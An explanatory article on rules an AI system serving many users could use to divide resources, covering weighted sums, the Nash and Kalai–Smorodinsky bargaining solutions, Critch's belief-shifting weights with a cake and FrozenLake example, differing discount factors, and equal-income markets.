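# How an AI system serving many users could divide resources among them

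## The problem and the basic rules

An AI system that serves many users has to decide how much each one gets. A user here is any person or other agent whose preferences the system exists to serve. Users may want incompatible things, and energy, materials and computing time are scarce. A powerful enough system would also shape the world long after its first users made their requests, so their preferences about the distant future can conflict too. A distribution rule is a procedure for settling these conflicts. It takes the users, their preferences and the available resources, and returns either an allocation (who gets what) or a policy (what the system will do).

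Some users want resources for their own purposes, such as a longer life, a laboratory or computing time for a private project, and do not mind what others do with their shares. Other users care how the whole world turns out. Someone who wants no animal to suffer anywhere gains little from an equal share of the universe if a neighbour runs factory farms on his. A rule that only specifies each user's share is enough if all users are of the first kind. Otherwise, the result for some users depends on what others do with their shares, so the rule has to choose among whole policies.

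Most people probably have some goals that only they value and some that many others share. In *Moral public goods are a big deal*, Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, places goals on a spectrum from idiosyncratic to widely shared. People can all gain if each moves some resources from their idiosyncratic goals to the shared ones. This requires a mixture of motives, because people with identical values would have no need to trade and people with completely different values would have no common goal to support. Forethought considers a mixture reasonably likely. A rule that only divides resources leaves users to find these gains themselves.

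The question came up for AI in the discussion under "Morality is Scary", a 2021 post by Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophy. Dai worried that most people's morality comes from competition for status rather than reflection, so even an AI faithful to human values might produce a bad future. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replied that a reasonable way of combining values should at least give each person a private world, and proposed bargaining as the way to do this. Joe Collman, another participant, raised cases in which people copy themselves, and remarked that some mechanism must distribute resources reasonably, though "it's not entirely clear what that should be". Kosoy was drawing on bargaining theory, a branch of economics. Economists in that field had by then spent seventy years on a simpler version of the problem, in which the list of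 people never changes.

### Utility, feasible outcomes and the fallback

A utility function assigns each outcome a number that represents how strongly a user prefers it, including outcomes far in the future. The numbers come from choices between gambles. The scale can run from 0 for a user's worst outcome to 1 for her best. If she is indifferent between a third outcome and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of the best and a 30 percent chance of the worst, the third outcome has utility 0.7.

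Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, used utility functions of this type and pointed out that a person's choices don't determine a unique one. If u describes someone's preferences, so does au + b, for any positive number a and any number b. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures with a different zero and a different size of degree. Two users' choices therefore can't show whether a gain of 0.7 for one of them is larger or smaller than a gain of 0.7 for the other.

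Each option gives every user some utility, so one can plot it as a point with one coordinate per user. The feasible set is the collection of all these points. Because the system can also choose randomly between two options, with any probabilities, every point on the line segment between two feasible points is feasible too. Such a set is called convex.

An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no change could make one user better off without making another worse off. Allowing coin tosses between policies can change which outcomes are Pareto-optimal. Suppose one policy gives two users utilities of 1 and 0.2, a second gives them 0.2 and 1, and a compromise gives each 0.55. A fair coin toss between the first two policies gives each user 0.6 in expectation, so the compromise is no longer Pareto-optimal.

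The fallback outcome is what each user gets if they reach no agreement. Bargaining theory calls it the disagreement point, and some authors call it the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". When a buyer and a seller haggle, the fallback is clear because each keeps what they have. It is much less clear for an AI system, where candidates include the world as it would be without the system, an equal split, and open conflict.

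### The weighted sum

The simplest rule multiplies each user's utility by a weight, adds up the results and picks the outcome x with the highest total:

w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

Maximizing a weighted sum with positive weights always gives a Pareto-optimal result, since any change that helped someone and hurt nobody would raise the total. The best-known argument for using a sum is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, but it does not determine what the weights should be. Multiplying a user's utility function by ten has the same effect as multiplying that user's weight by ten, and the user's choices are compatible with either scale. "Equal weights" therefore has no meaning until someone decides how to compare one user's utility with another's. The rule also does not take the fallback into account, so it can leave a user worse off than with no agreement.

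### The Nash solution

Nash's rule measures every user's gain from the fallback and maximizes the product of the gains. With dᵢ for user i's utility at the fallback, it picks the outcome, among those that leave nobody below the fallback, with the highest value of

(u₁(x) − d₁) × (u₂(x) − d₂) × … × (uₙ(x) − dₙ)

Doubling one user's scale doubles every one of these products and so leaves their order unchanged. Nash did not begin with the product, however. He set down conditions that a fair bargain between two rational people should meet, and showed that only this rule meets them:

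- The result does not depend on the arbitrary zero and scale of either utility function.
- No other feasible outcome is better for both people.
- If the feasible set is symmetric between the two, they gain equally. Nash read this condition as equality of bargaining skill.
- If the feasible set shrinks but the chosen outcome remains available, it remains the choice. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives.

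The proof starts by rescaling both utility functions so that the fallback is at (0, 0) and the outcome with the largest product is at (1, 1). No feasible point can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because a lottery between such a point and (1, 1) could reach a product above 1. The whole feasible set therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the two people and has (1, 1) on its outer edge. If that square were the feasible set, efficiency and symmetry would leave (1, 1) as the only possible answer. Cutting the square down to the real feasible set removes only unchosen options, so by the last condition (1, 1) is still the answer.

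Nash imagined two men, Bill and Jack, who can barter but have no money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box. Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. With the values Nash gave each item for each man, the product of their gains is highest when Bill hands over everything but the box and Jack hands over everything but the hat. Bill then gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. Maximising the equally weighted sum of their gains would instead leave the ball with Bill, who values it at 2, while Jack values it at 1. The total gain would rise from 17 to 18, but Jack's gain would fall to 4 and the product to 56. Maximising the product favours whoever has gained little so far, because one extra unit of gain is a larger proportional increase for that person.

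### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

The condition on irrelevant alternatives has drawn most of the criticism. Suppose a system can follow one of three policies or choose among them at random. The first gives Carol a utility of 1 and Dan 0, the second gives Carol 0 and Dan 1, and the third gives both of them 0.75. If each has a fallback utility of 0, the Nash solution is the third policy. If the third policy is then replaced by one that gives Carol 1 and Dan 0.7, the most Dan can get for any given utility of Carol's is at least as high as before, and nearly always higher. Yet the Nash solution moves to the new policy, and Dan's utility drops from 0.75 to 0.7.

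Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms also singles out exactly one solution for two people. They kept efficiency, symmetry and independence of scale, but replaced the condition on irrelevant alternatives with monotonicity. Under monotonicity, the first person's result must not fall if the second person's best possible result is unchanged and, at every utility level the second might demand, the most the first can get is at least as high as before.

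Their rule compares each user's gain with the largest gain that user could have had. Let mᵢ be the highest utility user i could reach without pushing anyone else below the fallback. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the feasible outcome for which

uᵢ(x) − dᵢ = t × (mᵢ − dᵢ) for every user i

with the fraction t as high as possible. On a graph for two people, one draws a straight line from the fallback to the point where both get their maximum, which is normally out of reach, and stops where the line leaves the feasible set. Carol and Dan get 0.75 each in the first version of their problem. In the second they get about 0.77 each, through a lottery between the new policy and the one Dan likes best.

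We can show that no other rule works by rescaling so that the fallback is at (0, 0) and both maxima are at 1. The line then leaves the feasible set at some point (t, t). A smaller problem whose only options are the fallback, (1, 0), (0, 1), (t, t) and lotteries among them is symmetric, so its answer must be (t, t). Restoring the other options can only expand what each person can get, so by monotonicity neither may lose. Neither can gain without the other losing, so the answer stays at (t, t).

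Which axiom is better depends partly on what the rule is for. Someone who gives up a very attractive option can reasonably ask for something in return, but under Nash's condition they get nothing for it. A designer who cannot list every possible policy in advance still has a reason to prefer Nash's condition, because adding or removing policies that would never have been chosen does not change the result as long as the fallback stays the same. No rule can satisfy both axioms along with the three that the two sets share, because each full set allows only one rule and the two rules differ.

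For an AI system with many users, the product has the practical advantage that it extends easily to any number of people, while equal fractions do not. Suppose Carol gets all she wants from one policy and nothing from the other, Dan's case is the reverse, and Erin is fully satisfied by either. Choosing between the policies with a fair coin gives Carol and Dan each half of their maximum. Equal fractions would hold Erin to half as well, although she could have everything she wants without taking anything from the others. *An impossibility result concerning n-person bargaining games* shows that the equal-fractions rule is not always Pareto-optimal with more than two people, and that no Pareto-optimal rule keeps the other properties that characterize it for two.

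*Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) fixes this problem with a rule that raises the smallest fraction as far as possible, then the next smallest, and so on, which gives Erin her full satisfaction. However, the rule relies on weaker versions of two axioms. Monotonicity holds only between problems that are comparable in a defined sense, and the condition on irrelevant alternatives applies only when each person's best possible result stays the same.

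### Alice, Bob and 100 units

Suppose a system has 100 units of a resource to divide between two users who each care only about their own share. Alice's utility is the number of units she gets. Bob values each of his first 20 units equally and any further units at nothing. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. Designers can't infer the scale of Bob's utility from his choices, so one might assign 0.5 to each of his first 20 units and another might assign 2.

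| Rule | Units for Alice and Bob if a unit is worth 0.5 to Bob | Units for Alice and Bob if a unit is worth 2 to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted sum | 100 and 0 | 80 and 20 |
| Nash solution | 80 and 20 | 80 and 20 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 83.3 and 16.7 | 83.3 and 16.7 |
| Equal split | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |

One more unit for Alice adds 1 to the sum. If one more unit for Bob adds 0.5, he gets nothing, because every unit adds more when it goes to Alice. If it adds 2, he gets units until he has all he wants. If it adds exactly 1, every division that gives Bob between 0 and 20 units ties. Bob's wishes are the same in all three cases. His share depends on a number the designer chose, and no observation of Bob could show which number is right.

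Under the Nash solution, giving Bob b units produces a product proportional to (100 − b) × b. The product grows until b reaches 50, but Bob's utility stops rising at 20, so he gets 20 on either scale. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them the same fraction t of their maximum, which is 100 units for Alice and 20 for Bob. Since 100t + 20t can be at most 100, t is five sixths, and each gives up a sixth of their maximum. Both results are defensible. Giving Bob his full 20 units takes relatively little from Alice, but if both must make concessions, it is odd that only Alice makes one under the Nash solution.

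The example also illustrates the dispute over irrelevant alternatives. If the system drops every division that gives Alice more than 80 units, the Nash solution stays the same. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution shifts to 80 and 20, because Alice's best possible result is now 80 and both users can get their best results at once. Alice loses 3.3 units when the system drops options that were even better for her than the one she was getting.

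An equal split requires no information about what anyone wants, but it leaves Bob with 30 spare units, which are wasted unless he can pass them on.

Another way to keep the sum is to fix the scale. Relative utilitarianism rescales every utility function to run from 0 to 1, then adds them. Peitler, an economist at the University of Vienna, derives this rule from axioms that include the requirement that choosing at random among different actions should make a rational party neither strictly better nor strictly worse off. He argues that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are not rational in this sense. In the example, a unit becomes worth 0.01 to Alice and 0.05 to Bob, so Bob gets his 20 whatever scale the designer started from. But like the original sum, the rule still tends to give one side nearly everything. If Bob wanted up to 90 units, each would be worth slightly more than 0.011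 to him, and he would get all 90, leaving Alice with 10. The Nash solution would split the resource evenly, and Kalai–Smorodinsky would give Alice 52.6 and Bob 47.4.

### Questions to ask of any rule

The weighted sum requires a way to compare utilities between people. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions don't, but they require a fallback and the full shape of each user's utility function, which includes the user's attitude to risk. Suppose Bob could use all 100 units, but his utility is the square root of the number he gets. He would be as happy with 25 units for certain as with a coin toss between 100 and nothing. The Nash solution gives him 33.3 units and Kalai–Smorodinsky gives him 38.2. If he were indifferent to risk, both would give him 50. This is plausible as a prediction about bargaining, since cautious negotiators may well settle for less, but it is harder to defend as a principle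 for dividing a common resource.

These rules consider only utilities, so two disputes with the same feasible set and the same fallback get the same answer, even if one is about food and the other about monuments. De Clippel (2009) observes that most work on bargaining axioms takes this approach, while most of economics describes the goods themselves. He restates Nash's axioms for economic settings with lotteries and finds that they still lead to a single rule, but only if we also assume that preferences over unfeasible alternatives must not affect the outcome. A similar result holds for Kalai–Smorodinsky only if the parties may bargain over more than one good.

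Any rule that depends on users' preferences gives users a reason to misstate them. Nash avoided this problem by assuming that each person fully knows the other's tastes. Without that assumption, a user under a weighted sum can claim to feel everything ten times as strongly. That exaggeration gains nothing under the bargaining rules, but other lies can. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, Bob can claim to want 25 units instead of 20. The common fraction then falls to four fifths, which gives him the 20 he really wants. Alice can claim that anything short of all 100 units is worthless to her. Either bargaining rule would then toss a fair coin between giving her everything and giving Bob his 20. If the system gives her the other 80 when she loses, she gets 90 units on average, more than an honest answer would have brought her under either rule.

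The list of users may also change. Suppose a second user with Bob's tastes joins and the supply stays at 100 units. The Nash solution gives Bob and the newcomer 20 units each and reduces only Alice's share, from 80 to 60. Kalai–Smorodinsky reduces Alice's share from 83.3 to 71.4 and Bob's from 16.7 to 14.3, and gives the newcomer the same amount as Bob. The equally weighted sum gives Bob and the newcomer either nothing or 20 each, depending on the scale. An equal split gives each user a third and now wastes 26.7 units. Neither Nash's axioms nor those of Kalai and Smorodinsky determine whose share should shrink when a user joins, since none of them relates a problem with two users to a problem with three.

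## An agent whose priorities shift with its owners' predictions and patience

The bargaining rules above choose an outcome once, but an AI system acts many times and learns along the way. The users here are also the system's owners, a fixed group who build or buy it together. They may disagree about what it will find or how much the distant future matters. If they disagree about either, a Pareto-optimal system generally has to change the users' weights over time, favouring some more and others less, even if the users and their tastes stay the same.

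### Harsanyi's theorem and shared beliefs

Harsanyi's 1955 theorem supports the weighted sum for lotteries whose probabilities everyone accepts. It assumes that the users and the system each rank lotteries by the expected value of their own utility function, and that the system is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all the users are. The system's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the users' utility functions, plus a constant. If the system must also prefer one lottery to another whenever all the users do, none of the weights needs to be negative.

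A plot of the expected utilities that each policy gives two users shows why. A Pareto-optimal policy lies on the outer edge of the set of plotted points. Because the set is convex, a straight line can touch it at that point with the whole set on one side. Every point on the line has the same weighted sum of utilities, with weights that depend on the line's slope, and no policy gives a higher sum. The slope and weights can differ from point to point along the edge, which is why the theorem leaves the choice of weights open. The users might choose them by bargaining.

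The assumption about probabilities is strong. Two owners of a shared fund may both want it to grow, but if one expects a boom and the other a crash, they disagree about which lottery each investment represents.

### Weights that follow predictions

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worked out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) what a Pareto-optimal system must do when its owners have different beliefs. He and Stuart Russell, also an AI researcher at Berkeley, presented the same result in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) as relevant to contracts and treaties as well as machines. Critch's main motive was to make shared AI systems attractive to rivals. Two nations that can't agree on how a joint system should behave may each build their own, and a race between them would leave less time to make either system safe.

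Before the system starts, each owner judges a policy by her own beliefs. A coin toss between two policies still mixes these expectations in proportion, so the feasible set is still convex and the straight-line argument still works. Any Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximizes

w₁ × E₁[u₁] + w₂ × E₂[u₂]

for some weights w₁ and w₂, where E₁ is the expectation according to the first owner's beliefs and E₂ the expectation according to the second's.

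The weights in this formula are constant, but they apply to a policy judged in advance. An owner's expectation is an average over everything the system might observe, and each observation o counts in proportion to the probability Pᵢ(o) that the owner gives it. The system can plan separately for each observation. So once it has seen o, the best policy chooses the action that maximizes

w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[u₁ | o] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[u₂ | o]

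Each owner's weight is now their original weight multiplied by the probability they gave to what the system saw. After a series of observations, the multiplier is the probability the owner gave to the whole series, given the system's own actions. If the owners share beliefs, both multipliers are always equal, and the result reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weights.

The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating the probabilities of competing hypotheses. Critch uses this in his proof by imagining a hidden coin that decides which of the two owners has both the correct beliefs about the world and the right goals. An agent with a single utility function and uncertainty about the coin would act exactly as the Pareto-optimal system does. Critch emphasizes that the coin is a fiction, since being right about the facts doesn't make anyone's goals better. He adds that a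 person who balanced several outlooks this way might experience the shift as discovering the answer to a moral question.

The formula also requires the system to judge how well an action serves each owner by that owner's beliefs. If Alice believes that a treatment works and Bob does not, the system estimates what the treatment would do for Alice's goals from her beliefs and for Bob's goals from his, after updating both sets of beliefs on what it has observed. It does not use a forecast of its own, which is strange when the system may know more than either owner. But if both owners trusted the system's forecasts more than their own, they would adopt them, their beliefs would coincide, and the weights would stop changing.

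### A bet on the colour of a cake

In the example that both papers use, Alice and Bob own a robot that will soon have to divide a cake. The robot can give the whole cake to either of them or cut it in half. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will be red, while Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green.

If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. Suppose the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27. Bob, given his own beliefs, also expects 27, so both prefer this bet to an even split.

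Equal starting weights lead to this policy. When the robot sees a red cake, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to one, these are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice everything scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, cutting the cake scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20, and giving Bob everything scores 3. If the cake is green, the weights are swapped and giving Bob everything scores 27.

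No fixed weights can achieve this. Let r be Alice's weight and 1 − r Bob's. Whatever the colour, giving Alice the cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and cutting it scores 20. The robot therefore cuts every cake if r is between one third and two thirds. Below one third it gives every cake to Bob, and above two thirds it gives every cake to Alice. At exactly one third, cutting the cake ties with giving it to Bob, so the robot could choose between them based on the colour. Even then Alice can't expect more than 20, and the same limit applies to Bob at two thirds.

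| Policy | Red cake | Green cake | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, r between ⅓ and ⅔ | Half each | Half each | 20 | 20 |
| Fixed weights, r above ⅔ | All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |
| Shifting weights | All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| Shifting weights, if Bob claims to be undecided | Half each | All to Bob | 18 | 29 |

The gain from the bet exists only in the owners' expectations. Once the robot has seen the cake, one of them has 30 and the other has nothing, for a total of 30 instead of 40. Suppose the true probability of red is p. Alice averages more than 20 only if p is above two thirds, and Bob only if p is below one third. They can't both gain at the same p, so anyone with a single estimate of p would conclude that the bet harms at least one of them on average.

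Economists call this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. Disagreements about goals and facts can cancel out, leaving a superficial consensus. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) identifies this as the source of a family of impossibility theorems about combining preferences. The problem can remain even when people share the same beliefs, if those beliefs are imprecise. In that paper, each person has a set of plausible probabilities and refuses to rank X at least as high as Y if any probability in the set favours Y. People with the same set but different tastes can then refuse the same ranking because of different probabilities.

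A designer could respond by ignoring unanimous preferences that rest on conflicting beliefs. The robot would then cut the cake. This protects the owner who is wrong, but each owner thinks the other is wrong, so each would see the protection as a loss of 7. If the shared system is meant to persuade rivals not to build separate ones, this loss matters even though it is partly imaginary.

The last row of the table shows that an owner can also exploit the rule. Bob is 90 percent sure of green, but he can claim to consider both colours equally likely. When the cake is red, the weights then become 0.45 for Alice and 0.25 for Bob. Cutting the cake scores 14 and giving it all to Alice scores 13.5, so Bob gets half instead of nothing. He still gets all of a green cake. By his real beliefs he expects 29 instead of 27, while Alice expects 18, less than she would get if the robot cut every cake.

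The theorem doesn't give owners a reason to be honest, which Critch lists as an open problem. It assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree after learning them. In practice, Bob may know something that Alice does not, and Alice might then reasonably offer him a higher weight in exchange for the information. Like the original weighted sum, the rule ignores the fallback. Critch notes that a system that serves only one owner is also Pareto-optimal.

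### A small test in a simulated world

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, programmed an agent that follows the theorem. They adapted FrozenLake, a simple simulation in which an agent moves across an icy grid towards a goal. The first owner wanted the agent to reach one goal and believed every move would work as intended. The second wanted it to reach another goal and believed the ice was slippery, giving each move a 20 percent chance of sending the agent to the wrong neighbouring square.

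In the first run, the ice was not slippery. The agent initially headed for the second owner's goal. The first owner had given each successful move a probability of 100 percent and the second had given it 80 percent, so each success reduced the second owner's weight relative to the first's by a fifth. After eight successes in a row, that relative weight had fallen to about 17 percent of its starting value, and the agent turned towards the first owner's goal. In the second run, the ice was slippery and the first move failed. The first owner had given this a probability of zero, so his weight immediately became zero and the agent went to the second owner's goal.

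Desai and colleagues also wanted to know when the losing owner would notice, because an owner who no longer expects anything from the system might stop cooperating. At each step they ran 100 simulations in which that owner's beliefs about the ice were true, and measured how much reward the owner could still expect. In the first run, the second owner's expectations stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. She still believed the ice was slippery and could attribute the eight successes to luck, so from her point of view the system abandoned her because of a lucky streak. In the second run, the first owner's expectations collapsed after one move.

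The experiment confirms that the theorem can be implemented in a working program and illustrates how abruptly influence can shift. It can't show whether people would accept the outcome, since both owners were sets of beliefs and goals in the program. NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, published the referees' reports with the paper. The referees asked for larger and more varied tests. One doubted that people would insist on Pareto-optimality, because they often prefer a fairer outcome to an efficient one that favours the other side. Another pointed out that the agent doesn't learn from rewards, so the work is planning under uncertainty rather than reinforcement learning. The same referee thought that the rule removes the problem of cheating, because it rewards owners whose models fit the observations, but Bob's claim to be undecided about the cake is a counterexample.

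### Owners who differ in patience

The weights can shift even if everyone agrees on the facts. Economists describe patience with a discount factor, which is the value today of one unit of utility in the next period. With a discount factor of 0.95, one unit t periods ahead counts as 0.95ᵗ now. Someone with this discount factor makes the same choices as someone who values all periods equally but sees a 5 percent chance that each period will be the last. A discount factor therefore works much like a probability, and patience affects the weights in much the same way as predictions do.

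Suppose a system receives one unit of a resource each period and can't store it. It divides each unit between two owners whose utility is the logarithm of what they get. Ada is impatient, with a discount factor of 0.95, and Bertha is patient, with a discount factor of 0.99. (Their names come from an example in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* by Millner and Heal (2016).) The system gives both the same starting weight and maximizes the sum of their discounted utilities.

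Each period's unit can be divided separately. If Ada gets the share a in period t, a little more for her adds utility at the rate 0.95ᵗ / a, and it costs Bertha utility at the rate 0.99ᵗ / (1 − a). The sum is highest when the two rates are equal, which gives

a / (1 − a) = (0.95 / 0.99)ᵗ

Bertha's share is therefore 0.99ᵗ / (0.95ᵗ + 0.99ᵗ). It is 50 percent at the start, 60 percent after 10 periods and almost 89 percent after 50.

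The equal starting weights count a permanent gain five times as heavily when Bertha gets it as when Ada does. A permanent gain of one unit of utility per period adds up to 20 for Ada and 100 for Bertha, because Bertha discounts later units less. One can correct for this by multiplying each owner's utility by one minus her discount factor. Ada then starts with five times Bertha's weight and gets five sixths of the first unit.

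| Period | Ada and Bertha, equal weights | Ada and Bertha, rescaled weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% and 50.0% | 83.3% and 16.7% |
| 10 | 39.8% and 60.2% | 76.8% and 23.2% |
| 25 | 26.3% and 73.7% | 64.1% and 35.9% |
| 50 | 11.3% and 88.7% | 38.9% and 61.1% |
| 100 | 1.6% and 98.4% | 7.5% and 92.5% |

With equal weights, Ada never gets more than half of any unit. Judged from the start, her whole stream is worth as much to her as a permanent share of about 30 percent, while Bertha's is worth as much to Bertha as a permanent share of about 85 percent. Ada would have no reason to accept this plan if she could have half of every unit instead. With rescaled weights, the plan is worth a permanent share of about 65 percent to Ada and about 60 percent to Bertha. Both gain compared with an equal split because Ada gets more of what arrives early and Bertha more of what arrives late. Influence shifts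 towards Bertha at the same rate in both cases, but only the rescaled weights give Ada a large enough early share to make up for it.

Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005) analysed this kind of division in general in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*. They showed that when a group shares a flow of resources efficiently, a member's consumption tends to rise over time if she is more patient than a weighted average of the group and to fall if she is less patient. The weights depend on how well each member tolerates ups and downs in consumption. A patient member who insists on perfectly steady consumption has no effect on the group's willingness to wait, because she never postpones anything.

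With logarithmic utility, a person's tolerance for fluctuations is proportional to what she consumes, so the shares serve as the weights. Under equal starting weights, the group of Ada and Bertha initially behaves as if it had a discount factor of 0.970, which rises to 0.985 after 50 periods. Gollier and Zeckhauser proved that a group becomes more patient over time whenever its members have different but constant discount rates and each member's tolerance for fluctuations rises with consumption. They also assumed that the members can commit to the entire plan at the start.

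### Keeping the plan or starting again

The need for commitment is easier to see in an example from *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011). Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 and Patience has one of 0.8, and they choose whatever gives the highest sum of their discounted utilities. They can have 10 units of utility each today or 15 each tomorrow. Today's option is worth 10 + 10 = 20 and tomorrow's is worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10 units now. If both options are one day further away, the earlier one is worth 13 and the later one 13.35, so they plan to wait. But when the day comes, the values are again 20 and 19.5, and they reverse their plan, even though each person's own preferences are consistent over time.

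Jackson and Yariv proved that this problem extends beyond sums. If members of a group have different discount factors, no method of combining their utility functions can be time-consistent, respect unanimous preferences and take more than one member into account. They define time consistency to mean that the ranking of two plans doesn't change when both are postponed by the same amount. The theorem is also the main result of the published version of *Collective dynamic choice* (2015).

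The proof starts from a result by the economist Tjalling Koopmans, which implies that a time-consistent group must have a single, constant discount factor. Suppose one member has a discount factor of 0, another has a discount factor of 1, and the group compromises on 0.5. A change would add 1 unit in the first period, remove 6 in the second and add 6 in the third. The first member counts only the first period, and the second counts all three equally, so each gains 1. But the group calculates 1 − 3 + 1.5 = −0.5 and rejects a change that both members want. Jackson and Yariv show how to construct such a case whenever the group's discount factor differs from everyone's. If it matches one member's, a similar construction shows that the group must follow that member in everything, provided that nobody else has the same discount factor. Majority voting doesn't solve the problem, because with three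 or more members it can produce cycles, in which the group prefers one plan to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

They also tested the idea in a laboratory, where participants chose payments for other people to whom the researchers had assigned different discount factors. Three quarters of the participants favoured early payments more when they were immediate, and fewer than 2 percent were time-consistent by this definition.

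Millner and Heal replied that the definition combines two separate requirements. The first, which is what people usually mean by time consistency, is that a plan that is best today should still be best tomorrow. The second is that the group should evaluate the future in the same way at every date. If the group gives up the second requirement, it can satisfy the first by multiplying each member's starting weight by that member's discount factor once for every period that has passed. Millner and Heal also pointed out that participants in the laboratory chose only once, so they never had a chance to abandon an earlier plan.

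These are the shifting weights in the division between Ada and Bertha. Under equal weights, a system that counts time from its launch will still want to give Ada 11.3 percent in period 50, as it planned. A system that treats every period as the first will abandon its plan. With rescaled weights, it would give Ada five sixths of every unit forever, and Bertha would never receive the larger share planned for her. If Bertha foresaw this, she would insist on a fixed equal split, and both would lose the gains from the original plan.

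Ada nevertheless has a reason to ask for a restart. In period 50 she discounts the future as she did at the beginning, but she gets only 38.9 percent of each unit under the rescaled plan. A restart would return her to 83.3 percent. Bertha has no reason to agree, because the rest of the plan is still Pareto-optimal and any change that helps Ada must harm Bertha. Ada can succeed only if she has some power over the system or Bertha, or if the system readily reopens old agreements.

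Millner and Heal's story about the original Ada and Bertha explains why many people would side with Bertha. The twins inherit a fortune on their sixtieth birthday, and a planner gives each half. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of her half and Bertha has saved most of hers. A planner who looks only at the future would split the remaining money equally again, giving some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Millner and Heal expect most people to find this unfair, since Ada has already enjoyed her money. They show that the shifting weights are equivalent to constant weights on each person's lifetime utility, counted from the day of the inheritance, so Ada's small share in later periods reflects what she received earlier.

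### Losing almost all influence by prior agreement

Under these rules, an owner can lose nearly all of their weight without doing anything wrong. Suppose Alice expects a sensor to give a positive reading 60 percent of the time, while Bob is certain that the figure is 50 percent. If Alice is right, 100 readings will typically reduce Bob's weight from one half to about 12 percent, and 300 readings will reduce it to about 0.2 percent. His mistake is small and may have nothing to do with the decisions he cares about. An impatient owner can lose nearly all of their weight even if their predictions are correct.

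Critch replies that the owners have to accept this, because if they refuse, some other policy exists that all of them would have preferred when they chose. The argument is correct, but whether an owner would have consented depends on the starting weights. Ada would have consented to the rescaled plan, which was better for her than a permanent equal split, but not to the plan with equal weights, which was worse. A user who joined later would not have consented to either.

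Ada's consent to the rescaled plan is also better informed than Bob's consent to a bet. Ada knows from the start how much she will get in every period and still prefers the early units, while Bob agrees to the bet only because he expects to win. So it matters whether the owners compare their evidence before they fix the policy. If Bob's confidence came from information that Alice could have corrected, the system would reduce his influence because of an avoidable error.

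How much an owner loses also depends on how certain he was. Suppose Bob initially thinks the sensor's correct figure is equally likely to be 50 or 60 percent. The probability he gives to any series of readings is then at least half of what Alice gives it. If they start with equal weights, his weight cannot fall below one third, however many readings follow. The first owner of the agent on the ice lost everything after one move because he had given no probability to being wrong. Owners could protect themselves by giving some probability to each other's views before the system starts.

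Designers could also set a minimum below which no owner's weight can fall. This would protect owners who were badly mistaken or who came to regret their impatience, but it would also rule out bets and trades that the owners wanted. If Alice and Bob each kept more than a third of the weight whatever the robot saw, the robot would cut every cake in half, and each would expect 20 instead of 27. Under equal weights, guaranteeing Ada at least a fifth of every unit would change the division from period 34 on, making her better off and Bertha worse off. If Ada had to give up some of her early share in return for the guarantee, she would prefer at the start to do without it, but in period 50 she might wish she had made that trade.

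## Equal ownership followed by trade

Ada and Bertha could have reached the rescaled plan without anyone choosing weights. Suppose the system gives each of them half of every future unit at the start and lets them trade. Ada trades some of her later units for some of Bertha's early ones. At market prices, this gives exactly the same division as the rescaled weights, but Bertha now owns her large share of the later units because she gave up early units for it.

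The general rule gives users equal shares of whatever the system controls and then lets them trade. These could be shares of computing capacity, or of distant galaxies that spacecraft might reach one day. If users trade for themselves, the system has to record ownership and enforce contracts, but it doesn't have to find out what anyone wants.

### Equal incomes and market prices

Economists call the formal version of this rule competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. Each user gets the same amount of an artificial currency, which buys only the resources on offer. Each then buys the bundle they like best within their budget. The equilibrium is a set of prices at which these purchases add up to exactly the available supply.

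Every user can afford an equal share of everything, so nobody ends up worse off than under an equal split. Every user could also have bought any other user's bundle, so nobody prefers someone else's bundle to their own. If users care only about their own holdings, the result is also Pareto-optimal. Suppose another allocation were better for Alice and no worse for anyone else. Alice's new bundle must cost more than her income, since otherwise she would have bought it, and every other user's new bundle must cost at least as much as their current one. Together, the new bundles would cost more than all the resources are worth, which is impossible.

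For a standard class of utility functions, the market allocation is also the Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the users' utilities, measured from a fallback in which everyone gets nothing. In this class, doubling a bundle doubles its utility, and an even mixture of two bundles is worth at least the average of the two. The class includes users who attach a fixed value to each unit of each resource, and users who need resources, such as processors and memory, in fixed proportions. The result goes back to a 1959 paper on racetrack betting pools by the mathematicians Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale.

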